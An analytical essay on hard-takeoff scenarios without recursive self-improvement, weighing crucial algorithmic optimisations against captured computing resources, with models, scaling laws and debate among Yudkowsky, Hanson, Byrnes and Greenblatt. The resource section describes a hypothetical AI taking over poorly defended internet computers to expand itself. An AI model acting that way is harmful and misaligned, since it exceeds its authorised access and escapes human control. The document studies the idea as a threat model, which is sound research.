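# Sudden AI advantage without recursive self-improvement: crucial optimisations and captured resources

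## What a hard takeoff without recursive self-improvement means

In writing about the future of artificial intelligence, a "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond any person's. A hard takeoff lasts minutes to months, too short for society to respond while it is under way. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades. Authors draw the line in different places. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts minutes, hours or days as fast and months or years as moderate. A hard takeoff as defined here therefore covers all of Bostrom's fast range and the short end of his moderate range.

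Most people who expect a hard takeoff expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI improves the design of AI and the improved AI does the same, faster or better. The best-known statement of this idea is a 1966 passage by I. J. Good, which Thorstad quotes. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

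A hard takeoff might not need recursive self-improvement. An AI could benefit from a crucial optimisation, a small change to its design or training that produces a disproportionately large increase in ability. It could also capture resources, suddenly gaining control, lawfully or unlawfully, of a large amount of something scarce, such as computing power, money or data. Either could put one system far ahead, even if it happened only once.

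### Where the idea comes from

Both possibilities came up in an online debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The posts are collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*; "foom" was the debaters' word for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson, the sceptic, was the first to write down something close to the two routes. On 16 November 2008 he listed factors that decide how far the best competitor in a market pulls away from the rest, using lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. One factor, "Lumpy Design", was that quality varies more when it depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones. Another, "Grab It First", was that whoever seizes a resource first gains a further advantage if seizing and defending it costs much less than it is worth.

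Yudkowsky's essay "Hard Takeoff" followed in December. He called recursive self-improvement the biggest contributor to a hard takeoff and the hardest to analyse, but "nowhere near being the only such factor". He pointed out that human intelligence had departed from what came before it without any such loop, and he took the closeness of humans and chimpanzees as a hint that a few last changes to a mind's design can matter enormously. He also imagined an AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet or rents more cloud computing.

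Yudkowsky wrote that the chimpanzee comparison only "lightly suggests" a threshold. His resource example concerned an AI that was already improving itself very slowly, so the captured computers would mainly speed up an existing loop. The clearest sign that he took the non-recursive case seriously is in the summary of the debate that Kaj Sotala wrote for Hanson and Yudkowsky. One of the futures Yudkowsky allowed for was an AI that cannot modify itself and that its programmers bring fairly smoothly to average human ability. To keep that path smooth, he had to assume that the AI already uses huge amounts of hardware or scales very poorly. Otherwise it could have a hard takeoff just by adding hardware.

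The short list that later readers know comes from Kruel (2012), *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, which questioned whether people should donate to the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called. Kruel treated the intelligence explosion as depending on five premises that must all be true: that fast recursive self-improvement is logically possible, physically possible, economically feasible and the default outcome of building general AI, and that people will develop such AI quickly. If the five premises were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 3 per cent.

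A reader answered in the comments that Kruel had concentrated on recursive self-improvement to the exclusion of other hard takeoff scenarios, and boiled Yudkowsky's essay down to these:

- Even if self-improvement soon hits a wall, a few crucial optimisations, or the capture of one important resource, will give the AI a massive advantage over humans.
- There may be a parallel hardware overhang. A hardware overhang is a state in which far more computing power exists than a newly found AI design needs in order to run, so the AI could grow a bigger "brain" or run as a whole society of copies.
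- There may be a serial hardware overhang. Processors carry out steps one after another far faster than neurons fire, so an AI could follow much longer chains of inference in the same time.

The reply is logically valid because, if a hard takeoff can happen in several ways, the product of the probabilities of Kruel's premises limits the probability of only one of them. Some of his other doubts still apply to the remaining routes because they don't depend on recursive self-improvement. He also asked whether fast computation alone is enough to overpower humanity, and whether an AI could acquire resources without its makers noticing.

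The summary also makes stronger claims than its source. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "lightly suggests" what the comment says "will" happen. The comment uses the chimpanzee precedent to support both optimisations and captured resources, although a small genetic difference is at most evidence about design. It also separates resource capture from the self-improving AI that Yudkowsky had in mind. The essay therefore gives less support than the comment implies to the claim that either route would be enough by itself, and that claim needs its own evidence.

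### Effective compute: design times computing power

All of these mechanisms fit into one small scheme. Let C be the computing power that a system can use. Let A be its algorithmic efficiency, which is how much ability its design yields from a given amount of computing power. The product A × C is the system's effective compute, and its ability is some increasing function of that product:

ability = f(A × C)

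A crucial optimisation makes A jump. Capturing computers makes C jump, and so does capturing money once it is spent on buying or renting computers. Data fit less neatly, but they are easiest to count under A because better data let a system learn more from the same computation. Recursive self-improvement, by contrast, is a rule about growth, under which the speed at which A rises depends on the ability already reached.

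Suppose A and C both start at 1, and human researchers double A every year while C stays fixed. For simplicity, let ability be proportional to A × C. In the last row of the table, an AI does the research instead. It starts at the human pace, and the growth rate of A rises in proportion to A × C.

| Case | A at the start | C at the start | A × C at the start | A × C a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
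| Ordinary progress | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tenfold crucial optimisation | 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Tenfold resource capture | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Both together | 10 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Recursive self-improvement, no jump | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |

After a year the loop looks like the weakest of the unusual cases, but its growth accelerates. Its first tenfold gain takes about sixteen months, the next under seven weeks, and the one after that less than five days. A one-off jump instead gives the system a head start worth 3.3 years of ordinary progress, after which A keeps doubling once a year as before.

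The loop can also slow down. If each improvement makes the next so much harder that the growth rate of A is inversely proportional to A, the first tenfold gain takes thirteen years and the second another 130. Thorstad raises this worry, citing an economic study which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while ever more labour and capital kept Moore's law (the doubling of hardware capacity every two years) going. He argues against *sustained* accelerating growth, which a single jump does not need. But then that jump, or a very small number of jumps, has to cover the whole distance, which is a demanding requirement too.

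The size of the jump required depends on f, which is poorly understood. In "Hard Takeoff" Yudkowsky guessed that for an AI somewhere between a brute-force chess program and a human mind, 10,000 times the computing power might produce only a tenfold gain in "optimization velocity". If ability in general followed that pattern, it would grow as the fourth root of effective compute, and a tenfold jump in A or C would raise it by a factor of about 1.8. Some of the advocates whom Thorstad quotes set their minimum target at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Reaching that target would take a jump by a factor of between a hundred million and a trillion on the fourth-root assumption, but only a hundred to a thousand on the proportional assumption in the table. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, so these figures are not estimates, but they show how much of the disagreement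 depends on one unknown exponent.

The scheme misses the serial overhang because C counts total operations and not how quickly they can follow one another. Multiplying A by C also suggests that more of one can always make up for less of the other, which may be false for poor designs. Kruel asked whether a chimpanzee brain sped up a million times would quickly reach human-level intelligence, and it is far from obvious that it would.

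A borderline case arises when an AI, rather than its programmers, finds the crucial optimisation. This is self-improvement, but it is recursive only if the AI's gains then lead it to find further improvements. A single discovery that leads to no others still counts as a jump in A.

### Measuring a discontinuity

A discontinuity is a jump above the past trend on some measure, and its size is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that the jump equals. If a measure has risen by 5 points a year and a new system scores 40 points above the trend value for that date, the discontinuity is eight years. For a measure that grows exponentially, the size depends on the ratio of the new result to the trend value. If the measure has doubled every two years, a result ten times the trend value is a discontinuity of 6.6 years, because a tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings.

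The comparison has to be with the trend's value on that date, because comparing with the last record would count ordinary progress since then as part of the jump. The same jump also equals fewer years of progress when a field moves faster. Where the measure doubles every four months, the same tenfold result is worth only 1.1 years. An advance that would have been a historic break in a slow field can therefore be modest in a fast one, even though the new system is just as much better than the old.

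A large discontinuity may not be important, since the measure may track something that hardly matters. Thorstad uses "discontinuity" differently, to mean a fundamental break in human history after which people's fate depends on how they deal with artificial agents. Even perfectly smooth technical progress could cause such a break.

### Fast, discontinuous, and to one party's benefit

People often conflate three claims about AI progress: that it will be fast, that it will be discontinuous, and that only one system or group will gain from it. Each can be true without the others, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

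Progress can be extremely fast without a discontinuity. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. A large discontinuity can also fall far short of a takeoff, as when a system leaps from a hundredth of human ability to a tenth and then resumes its old pace.

The distinction affects how much warning people would get. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts Yudkowsky's view with that of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects AI to follow a gradual exponential curve, much as British economic output did through the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, people would see that something drastic was happening before the situation became desperate, and would have time to test AIs slightly below human level and involve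 governments. They would have this warning only if the curve were reasonably slow as well as smooth. In the recursive row of the table, the curve is smooth throughout, but people who waited for the first tenfold gain before acting would have less than seven weeks until the second.

The two routes also differ in whether one party alone gains. Commenting on Hanson's list in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky noted that more than one actor can use a good design unless patents prevent it, whereas an AI that takes over the internet's poorly defended computers may then defend them against other AIs. Suppose a group holds 5 per cent of the world's computing power and seizes another 45 per cent from its rivals. Its own C rises tenfold and the rivals' combined share drops from 95 per cent to 50, though the world as a whole has no more computing power and no better AI design. If the group instead finds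 a tenfold optimisation and the method leaks at once, everybody's effective compute rises tenfold and its rivals still have nineteen times as much as it does. Hanson thought leaks of this kind explain why farming and industry, which arrived when information travelled more easily, produced much less lopsided results than the early competition between forms of life on Earth, in which the winner seems to have left no trace of any other.

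The strongest claim about one party is that it would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all others. A party can be ahead without having such a lead. The group in the example, after a tenfold gain in computing power, has only drawn level with the rest of the world combined. A party that could dominate also might not do so. In the same exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than any other might leave people entirely alone, depending on what it values.

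## The argument that a few design changes could be enough

Most small changes to a design bring small gains, so anyone arguing for a crucial optimisation must explain why some small change to an AI would multiply its algorithmic efficiency many times over. Yudkowsky offered several reasons in 2008. Later writers have added the idea that general intelligence depends on one fairly simple algorithm, which people either have not found yet or have only begun to use.

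### A missing part, a cascade or an insight

Yudkowsky's chimpanzee comparison can suggest that general intelligence is like a machine that does nothing until its last gear is fitted, but he qualified this at once. The brain cannot literally have evolved that way, because natural selection keeps a part only if it already helps the animals that have it. The brain must have worked before any final changes, and Yudkowsky accepted that anyone who believes in a sudden leap has to explain what those changes were. Perhaps the brain became able to model or control itself, or perhaps individuals became more curious. Greater curiosity would not mean a late jump for AI, since programmers could build it in early.

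Engineers don't face evolution's restriction. A reader of a later essay on the subject gave the example of a steam engine. Inventors developed it step by step from cruder engines that worked, but somebody who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position.

Yudkowsky's own guess was that human evolution had been a cascade, in which each improvement makes the next one easier to reach. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he sketched how it might have gone. Animals that could model one another's minds became better at modelling their own, which made language possible. Language led to politics, which strengthened selection for outwitting rivals. He did not insist on this order, only that the improvements lay close together, so that our ancestors "fell up the stairs" while evolution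 moved at a constant pace. He saw a similar cascade in the history of farming, where settled farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing.

A cycle is a very regular cascade, in which the output of a process becomes its input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Each atom that split caused k others to split on average. The reaction died away if k was below 1 and grew if k was above 1, and Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. Recursive self-improvement is close to being a cycle. Other cascades don't have to involve it, because people can find all the improvements.

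The reactor's arithmetic still helps show how large a cascade might get. Suppose that each improvement opens the way to r others on average. If r is below 1, the average total, including the first improvement, is 1/(1 − r). That is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. If each improvement multiplies efficiency by 1.5, two give a factor of 2.25 and ten give a factor of about 58. The size of the cascade therefore depends heavily on r, and nobody knows how to estimate r for AI research beforehand. Yudkowsky himself thought it very difficult to predict which things will cascade.

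In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky used "insight" for a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, such as Newton's calculus. Evolution's nearest equivalent is something like the ribosome, the part of the cell that builds proteins, which can make far more kinds of protein than it made when it first evolved. Evolution usually works more narrowly. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later to add 6 to odd numbers, until the special cases cover nearly everything they meet and general addition would no longer help them, whereas people can skip the special cases. He concluded that AI programmers with insights into intelligence may gain "discontinuous advantages" over those without, although nobody can repeat Newton's discovery to get a calculus twice as powerful.

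These mechanisms would give people different amounts of warning. A missing part would give almost none. A cascade begins with noticeable improvements, though people may not recognise them as the start of one. An insight may look unimportant at first because its main effect is to make later work easier, so whoever has it could be well ahead before the lead was visible in any product.

### The "one algorithm" argument

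AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a more general argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. If a technology is simple, people may discover it in a few steps, perhaps in one. If it is also valuable, each step should bring huge progress on some measure people care about. So if general intelligence is both simple and valuable, it might arrive in one or two large jumps.

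AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists a few reasons to think the algorithm for intelligence is simple. Evolution found intelligence relatively quickly. Some people find it conceivable that the mental moves needed for the board game Go are nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, may also already be the algorithm and need only adjustment and more hardware. In that case, the great insight has already been made, and any further jump would have to come from computing power.

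AI Impacts replies that society has invented many simple things before, and that large discontinuities are rare among technologies in general. Even if simple inventions cause them more often than complicated ones, any one simple invention would still be unlikely to cause one. An advocate can answer that intelligence is simpler than anything invented so far, but then needs a strong reason to believe it, and AI Impacts knew of none. It would have found the argument compelling if someone supplied that reason and also showed that very simple innovations tend to cause discontinuities, a pattern it had not detected in its own historical search.

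This is a good reply to anyone who argues from simplicity alone, because a design can be short to describe and still take a long time to find. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this point about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting text. He thought that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern LLM, even though it took many years of research to develop. A short description limits how many parts there are to discover, but whether there is a jump depends on whether half the parts are useful without the rest.

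The argument's other premise, that intelligence is valuable, may count against a jump. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers who can reach only 100 metres per second would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much per gun to pass that threshold. Bullet speed might jump, but the new gun would cost so much more that its value for money would not rise greatly. AI Impacts offers this as theory and is unsure how well the evidence supports it. The reasoning also holds only if developers know where the threshold is and can reach it sooner by spending more. They cannot invest in an insight that nobody has had, so the example counts more against sudden gains from known methods than from unknown ones.

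### Byrnes's brain-like paradigm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies what the brain can teach about future AI, gave a much more specific version of the argument in 2025. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out far better and faster than people in essentially every field, to come from a different kind of AI than LLMs. He did not think LLMs would ever be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He stated this belief without arguing for it, and expected events to settle the question quite soon.

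Byrnes's candidate for the new paradigm was the learning algorithm of the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and Byrnes saw it as one more or less uniform algorithm that starts out random and learns everything else. He called this a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". The recipe has to fit into a genome of some 25,000 genes that must also specify the rest of the body, and people with the same unmodified brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so by his account at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

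Byrnes guessed that an AI with human-level ability and speed would need about one gaming graphics card, both to train and to run. Training would take a thousandth of the computing power used for the LLMs of 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his figure comes to around 2 × 10²² FLOP. One commenter very roughly estimated a human lifetime of thinking at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $200,000. At that rate, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000. The world would then have an enormous hardware overhang, and he expected tens of thousands of groups and individuals to be able to afford a training run.

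Byrnes pointed out that different learning algorithms already get different performance from the same computing power, so the curves for LLMs need not apply to a new paradigm. His point allows for a method that needs much less computing power, but doesn't show that one exists. His figure depends on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, which he defended in other writings. A sceptical commenter put the number of synapses in the brain at about 100 trillion. If each one needs a byte of storage, the AI needs 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. But the commenter conceded that equating a synapse with one number in a neural network is only a rough assumption, so neither figure is conclusive.

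The new paradigm would look irrelevant for a long time, because it would attract little attention or money until it did things that LLMs could not. From that point, Byrnes guessed, it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He contrasted this with the forecast AI 2027, which estimated that crossing the same gap would take millions of person-years. His range in calendar time was zero to two years, with zero being the case where a single training run passed both thresholds. Two years is too long for a hard takeoff as defined here, but that period starts before the AI reaches human level, so the time from human level to superintelligence would be shorter.

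Byrnes thought an AI that learns as the brain does would need little extra work to go from useful to strongly superhuman. LLMs get most of their power from imitating human text, which in his view quickly brings them to what people already know and then stops helping. A brain-like AI has to work everything out for itself, so most of the work goes into making it useful at all. Byrnes compared it to AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but making it strongly superhuman afterwards takes little further research. The brain's algorithm could also be improved a lot with more neurons, higher speed and large numbers of copies that share what they learn. He expected a training run from a random starting state to adult human ability to take a couple of weeks.

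Most of this does not depend on recursive self-improvement. Byrnes used Bostrom's formula, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. People who expect LLMs to produce a fast takeoff usually think that improvement will keep getting harder, but that AI researchers will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes expected improvement to be easy once the right paradigm arrived, so ordinary human effort would be enough for a fast takeoff.

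At Byrnes's upper figure of 30 person-years, fifteen people could finish the work in two years without AI. If AI took over for the last ten person-years and worked ten times as fast as the whole team, the job would take about 17 months. A million person-years would occupy 10,000 researchers for a century, and only a huge acceleration by AI could fit that into months. Self-improvement therefore adds little to his scenario, but the LLM scenario depends on it. He thought Yudkowsky had overemphasised it, because an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already have passed the critical stage.

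### Would someone have found it already?

One objection, which Byrnes associated with Christiano's way of thinking, is that if a far more powerful kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes conceded that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are fairly rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but he gave some examples, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo bat", a reshaped baseball bat of 2025. He also pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, had stayed unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and that many proofs are elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover.

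Suitcases and bats show that people can overlook something simple and profitable, but neither gave anyone a thousandfold gain. A fourth example, the nuclear chain reaction, gave a gain much closer to that size, but it could hardly have come earlier because it depended on advances in physics. Byrnes took account of this and asked whether AI might also depend on understanding that nobody has yet. That is possible, but then the chain reaction is not evidence that people overlook huge gains within their reach.

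He put more weight on the cortex itself, as proof that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered. Some commenters disputed this. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning researchers have already worked out much of how the cortex works. The same commenter noted that several newer network designs match the transformer, the design behind LLMs, but don't substantially outperform it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replied that designs built on the same general approach could all share its limits.

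Greenblatt thought there was a better version of Christiano's objection. Before anyone had the complete version of a new paradigm, someone would have a weaker version, and people would use it together with LLMs. Progress might therefore speed up without a sudden jump. The first systems would also run on very large computers, because an inefficient early version would need that much computing power to be useful. He expected that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone with a much bigger cluster would have an AI that automated large parts of AI research.

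Byrnes asked people who expect a smooth takeoff what would hold the new AI back once it was impressive. Greenblatt's answer was computational efficiency. He said an early version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a lot of research. He also questioned the AlphaZero comparison, because Go and chess programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill. He estimated that getting from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

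Byrnes answered that his claim covered only the new AI's progress to superintelligence from the point where it can do impressive things that LLMs cannot. He doubted that mixing in imitation would help the AI before that point. He argued that a person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means, and that a reflex to repeat it instead would only hinder understanding. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from one another, and that engineers could probably exploit imitation better than the brain does.

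A new design might seem to come from nowhere for two different reasons. Suppose it has ten parts and researchers find one a year. In the first case, the parts do nothing until all ten are in place, and the finished design is 1,024 times as efficient as the crude first version, so the whole gain comes in the tenth year. In the second case, each part doubles efficiency, but an established technology is already 500 times as efficient as the crude version. Nobody has much reason to adopt the new design until the ninth part brings it to 512 times. Outsiders may be astonished when the tenth part arrives a year later, but the design is then only about twice as efficient as the established technology. The presence of LLMs can therefore explain why a rival paradigm goes unnoticed, but it cannot explain a large jump. For that, Byrnes needs the remaining improvements to be very large or to follow within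 months, so his argument depends almost entirely on his estimate of at most 30 person-years.

One of Christiano's own opinions supports that estimate. In 2018 he wrote that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could plausibly get near the best existing results in about three years (quoted in Byrnes, 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). If researchers reach the ceiling of a method that quickly, a new paradigm could mature very soon after somebody finds it. Byrnes thought the history of LLMs mildly supported this view. He relied partly on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments accounted for less than tenfold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. Commenters objected that those experiments left out dozens of innovations, and Byrnes did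 not consider the analogy with LLMs very strong evidence.

### Many innovations and much accumulated content

Hanson has a deeper objection. He thinks ability comes from many modest innovations and a great deal of accumulated content, meaning the knowledge and specialised skills that a mind or an economy builds up. If he is right, then by his own test of "Lumpy Design", the quality of AI systems would vary little between competitors.

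A hundredfold gain in efficiency might come from one discovery or from twenty that each multiply efficiency by 1.26. In the first case, a group that has made the discovery is a hundred times as efficient as one that has not. In the second, a leader with fifteen of the twenty improvements is only about three times as efficient as a rival with ten. For a hundredfold lead, it would have to find all twenty and keep them secret while its rivals found none.

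Yudkowsky put much less weight on content. He wrote in "Hard Takeoff" that he would not fear Cyc, a long-running project that enters common-sense facts into a computer by hand, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. Byrnes would answer the content objection by saying that the new AI acquires its own content. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to learn industrial design can do so. His superintelligence might begin with no knowledge of cryptocurrency, spend a day reading and experimenting, and surpass every expert.

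This is a serious answer where the knowledge an AI needs is already written down or can be generated by practice. It is weaker for knowledge that nobody has yet. One commenter noted that game-playing programs get unlimited practice and an exact score using almost no resources, whereas in most other fields failed experiments use up resources. Greenblatt doubted that the distinction between a learning AI and a research project that trains an AI mattered much to the speed of takeoff, as long as either was fast and needed few resources. On Hanson's view too, a few design changes could produce a superb learner. How soon that learner became highly capable would then depend on how much it had to find out from the world.

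### What theory can establish

Readers of the original debate had already noticed that it is hard to get from mechanisms to forecasts. One commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* complained that the reactor story shows a cycle causing a discontinuity, which Hanson would not have disputed, but doesn't show where Hanson's reasoning goes wrong. Another observed that Fermi had a precise model and tested its predictions, whereas Yudkowsky had no model that could quantify his, so the story showed only that a later change of pace was plausible. Seventeen years later, a commenter on Byrnes's essay similarly complained that he had combined fairly uncontroversial points about the limits of present methods with a controversial prediction based on intuition.

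A sudden jump is possible in theory, because a small change to an algorithm can produce a large gain. The ten-part example shows that the same discoveries, made at the same pace, can yield either steady progress or a single leap. The leap occurs if the parts are of little use separately, or if one discovery makes the others so easy that they arrive almost together. In either case, it also requires that developers could not have achieved most of the gain earlier by using more money and hardware with an inferior design. For one group to pull ahead, its rivals must also be unable to copy the change before the group has made use of it.

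Whether AI research meets these conditions is an empirical question, and people who know the arguments well disagree about it. Greenblatt found most of Byrnes's reasoning unpersuasive. He gave about a 3 per cent chance to the extreme case, in which a small team with little hardware goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, and does so before any better-resourced group has powerful AI. But he gave around a 10 per cent chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there will be a sudden algorithmic jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress, perhaps a 400-fold gain in effective compute. He thought people who work on AI safety tend to underrate that possibility.

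## The argument that capturing resources could be enough

An AI whose design has stopped improving could still become more powerful by getting more computers to run on. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a thousand processors that is improving itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind will take another fifty years. It therefore examines the code of operating systems, routers and other internet software, and takes over all the poorly defended computers online. Yudkowsky thought this might take only fairly low-grade reasoning about millions of bytes of code, not what people would call genius. An AI could also expand lawfully if it discovered a service with practically unlimited demand, by renting huge amounts of computing power and using half of it to pay the bills. He called such a windfall a "resource bonanza".

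Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make this AI only ten times as fast at improving things. The fifty years of work would then take five, which is still a soft takeoff. But he expected the AI to speed up further, because each later improvement would run on 10,000 times as much hardware and so be more likely to lead to other improvements. He compared this to adding uranium to a reactor like Fermi's. Atoms split just as before, but each neutron has more uranium to travel through, so each split can cause more than one further split on average.

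This argument has two forms. In the trigger form, captured computers push slow self-improvement past a critical point, after which it runs away. In the pure form, it is enough that the computers make the AI more capable or let it run more copies of itself. Only the pure form is independent of recursive self-improvement. The reader who answered Kruel needed the pure form, because if an AI's self-improvement has stalled, more computers can't make it run away.

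*Why AI may not foom*, an essay on the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, objects that the trigger form's reactor comparison gives no idea of the time scale. The neutron activity in Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes, but that figure can't be used to estimate how long an AI needs to find its next improvement. In the essay's simpler model, an AI improves its software at a rate proportional to the software's quality multiplied by its hardware. An AI that matched all the world's AI researchers after 80 years of research would progress at their pace and take about 58 years to double the quality of its software.

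If that AI captured 10,000 times as much hardware, the doubling time in the model would fall to about two days. With Yudkowsky's tenfold gain in speed, the doubling time would be almost six years. So even the trigger form of the argument depends heavily on how much an AI gains from extra computing power, and the pure form depends almost entirely on this.

### What 10,000 times the computing power buys

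Chess programs provide some of the oldest evidence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky considered the objection that exponentially greater investment brings only linear gains, since most problems have exponentially many solutions to search through. Chess fits this pattern. Each tenfold increase in computing power, for example, lets a given program search a fixed number of moves deeper and adds roughly the same number of points to its Elo rating, the standard rating for chess players.

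But better software made chess programs stronger even with less computing power. Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, which he rated at about 2,700 Elo on 11.8 billion operations a second, with a later program rated at 3,202 on 2.4 billion. The later program used a fifth of the computing power and led by about 500 points, which means an expected score of about 95 per cent. He also listed processes with quite different returns, including the growth of the human brain, where design and size changed together, and concluded that no single law covers them all.

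Large language models have their own measured curve. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models of many sizes. When neither data nor model size holds training back, the model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the computing power used to train it:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

The table sets this law beside Yudkowsky's guess, read as a fourth root.

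| Increase in computing power | Gain in speed of improvement, on Yudkowsky's guess | Fall in prediction error, with exponent 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 11% |
| 100 times | 3.2 times | 21% |
| 10,000 times | 10 times | 37% |
| 1,000,000 times | 32 times | 50% |

The two right-hand columns measure different things, and neither measures ability. The error is on a logarithmic scale, so a fall of 37 per cent is larger than it may look. If the error falls from 3 to 1.9, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next piece of text rises from about 5 per cent to 15 per cent. The formula doesn't show whether that is enough for a new skill.

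The result also depends on how researchers treat the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the error it causes as a separate term. By their figures, 10,000 times the computing power cuts the removable part of the error by about three quarters, although the total error falls much less. Both laws describe an existing method. They don't support the idea that computing power alone produces a sudden leap in prediction, but they don't rule out that a smooth fall in error could produce a sudden leap in something people care about more.

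### A larger model, faster copies or more copies

One way to use captured computers is to train a new model, usually a larger one with more data, and this is the use to which the scaling laws apply. It is slow, because a trained network has a fixed number of parameters (the adjustable values that hold what it has learned), and a bigger network needs a new training run of weeks or months. The computers also need fast links to one another, so a million hijacked home computers are a poor substitute for a data centre, even though their combined computing power is large.

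Running more copies of an existing model takes much less time than training a new one. Extra copies are ideal for work that splits into independent pieces, such as probing a million computers for the same flaw. They also help with a single hard problem if somebody can check the answers. If each copy makes one independent attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred copies have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and a thousand are almost certain to get one. Extra copies don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem, and they help much less if nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

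Other work has steps that depend on the result of the step before. If a fraction s of a job has to proceed in sequence, n copies finish it this many times as fast as one copy:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

This is Amdahl's law. With s at 5 per cent, even a million copies finish only about twenty times as fast as one. *Why AI may not foom* uses the same reasoning against rapid self-improvement. A programmer who spends 5 per cent of the day looking through code becomes only about 5 per cent faster if the looking takes no time.

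A copy that runs twenty times as fast shortens both the sequential and the divisible parts of the work, but it doesn't shorten the time spent waiting for physical processes, such as a chemistry experiment that takes a week.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggests that a group is more a way of working faster or better than a separate kind of intelligence. Yudkowsky doubted that groups were a good way to do this, and argued in "Hard Takeoff" that a thousand scientists who talk to one another cannot match one scientist who has read every paper and can connect their contents directly. He thought only a foolish boss would replace a programmer who has ten years' experience with ten who have one year each.

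Copies of an AI might cooperate better than people do. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) lists faster communication and better coordination of goals among the likely advantages of such copies. A reader of that article replied that large groups of programs also have familiar weaknesses, since they must keep working when some members fail or mislead the rest. Identical copies also bring the same knowledge to a problem, so the thousandth copy may add little even where the work divides easily.

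### Hardware overhang

An AI might not need to seize resources if its makers already have far more computing power than it needs. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts this with a world where the software arrives before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is expensive and remains rare.

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered which of these worlds to expect. They started from a forecast that several AI researchers had made in different versions. It held that cheap computers would surpass the processing power of the human brain within a few decades and that the software would follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics usually disputed the second step, since having powerful hardware doesn't mean knowing how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow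 if the critics were right.

Sandberg set out the answer in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. Perhaps research was the bottleneck. Insights are rare, and researchers must wait for the results of one experiment before they can design the next, so ten thousand people probably cannot do in one year what a thousand people do in ten.

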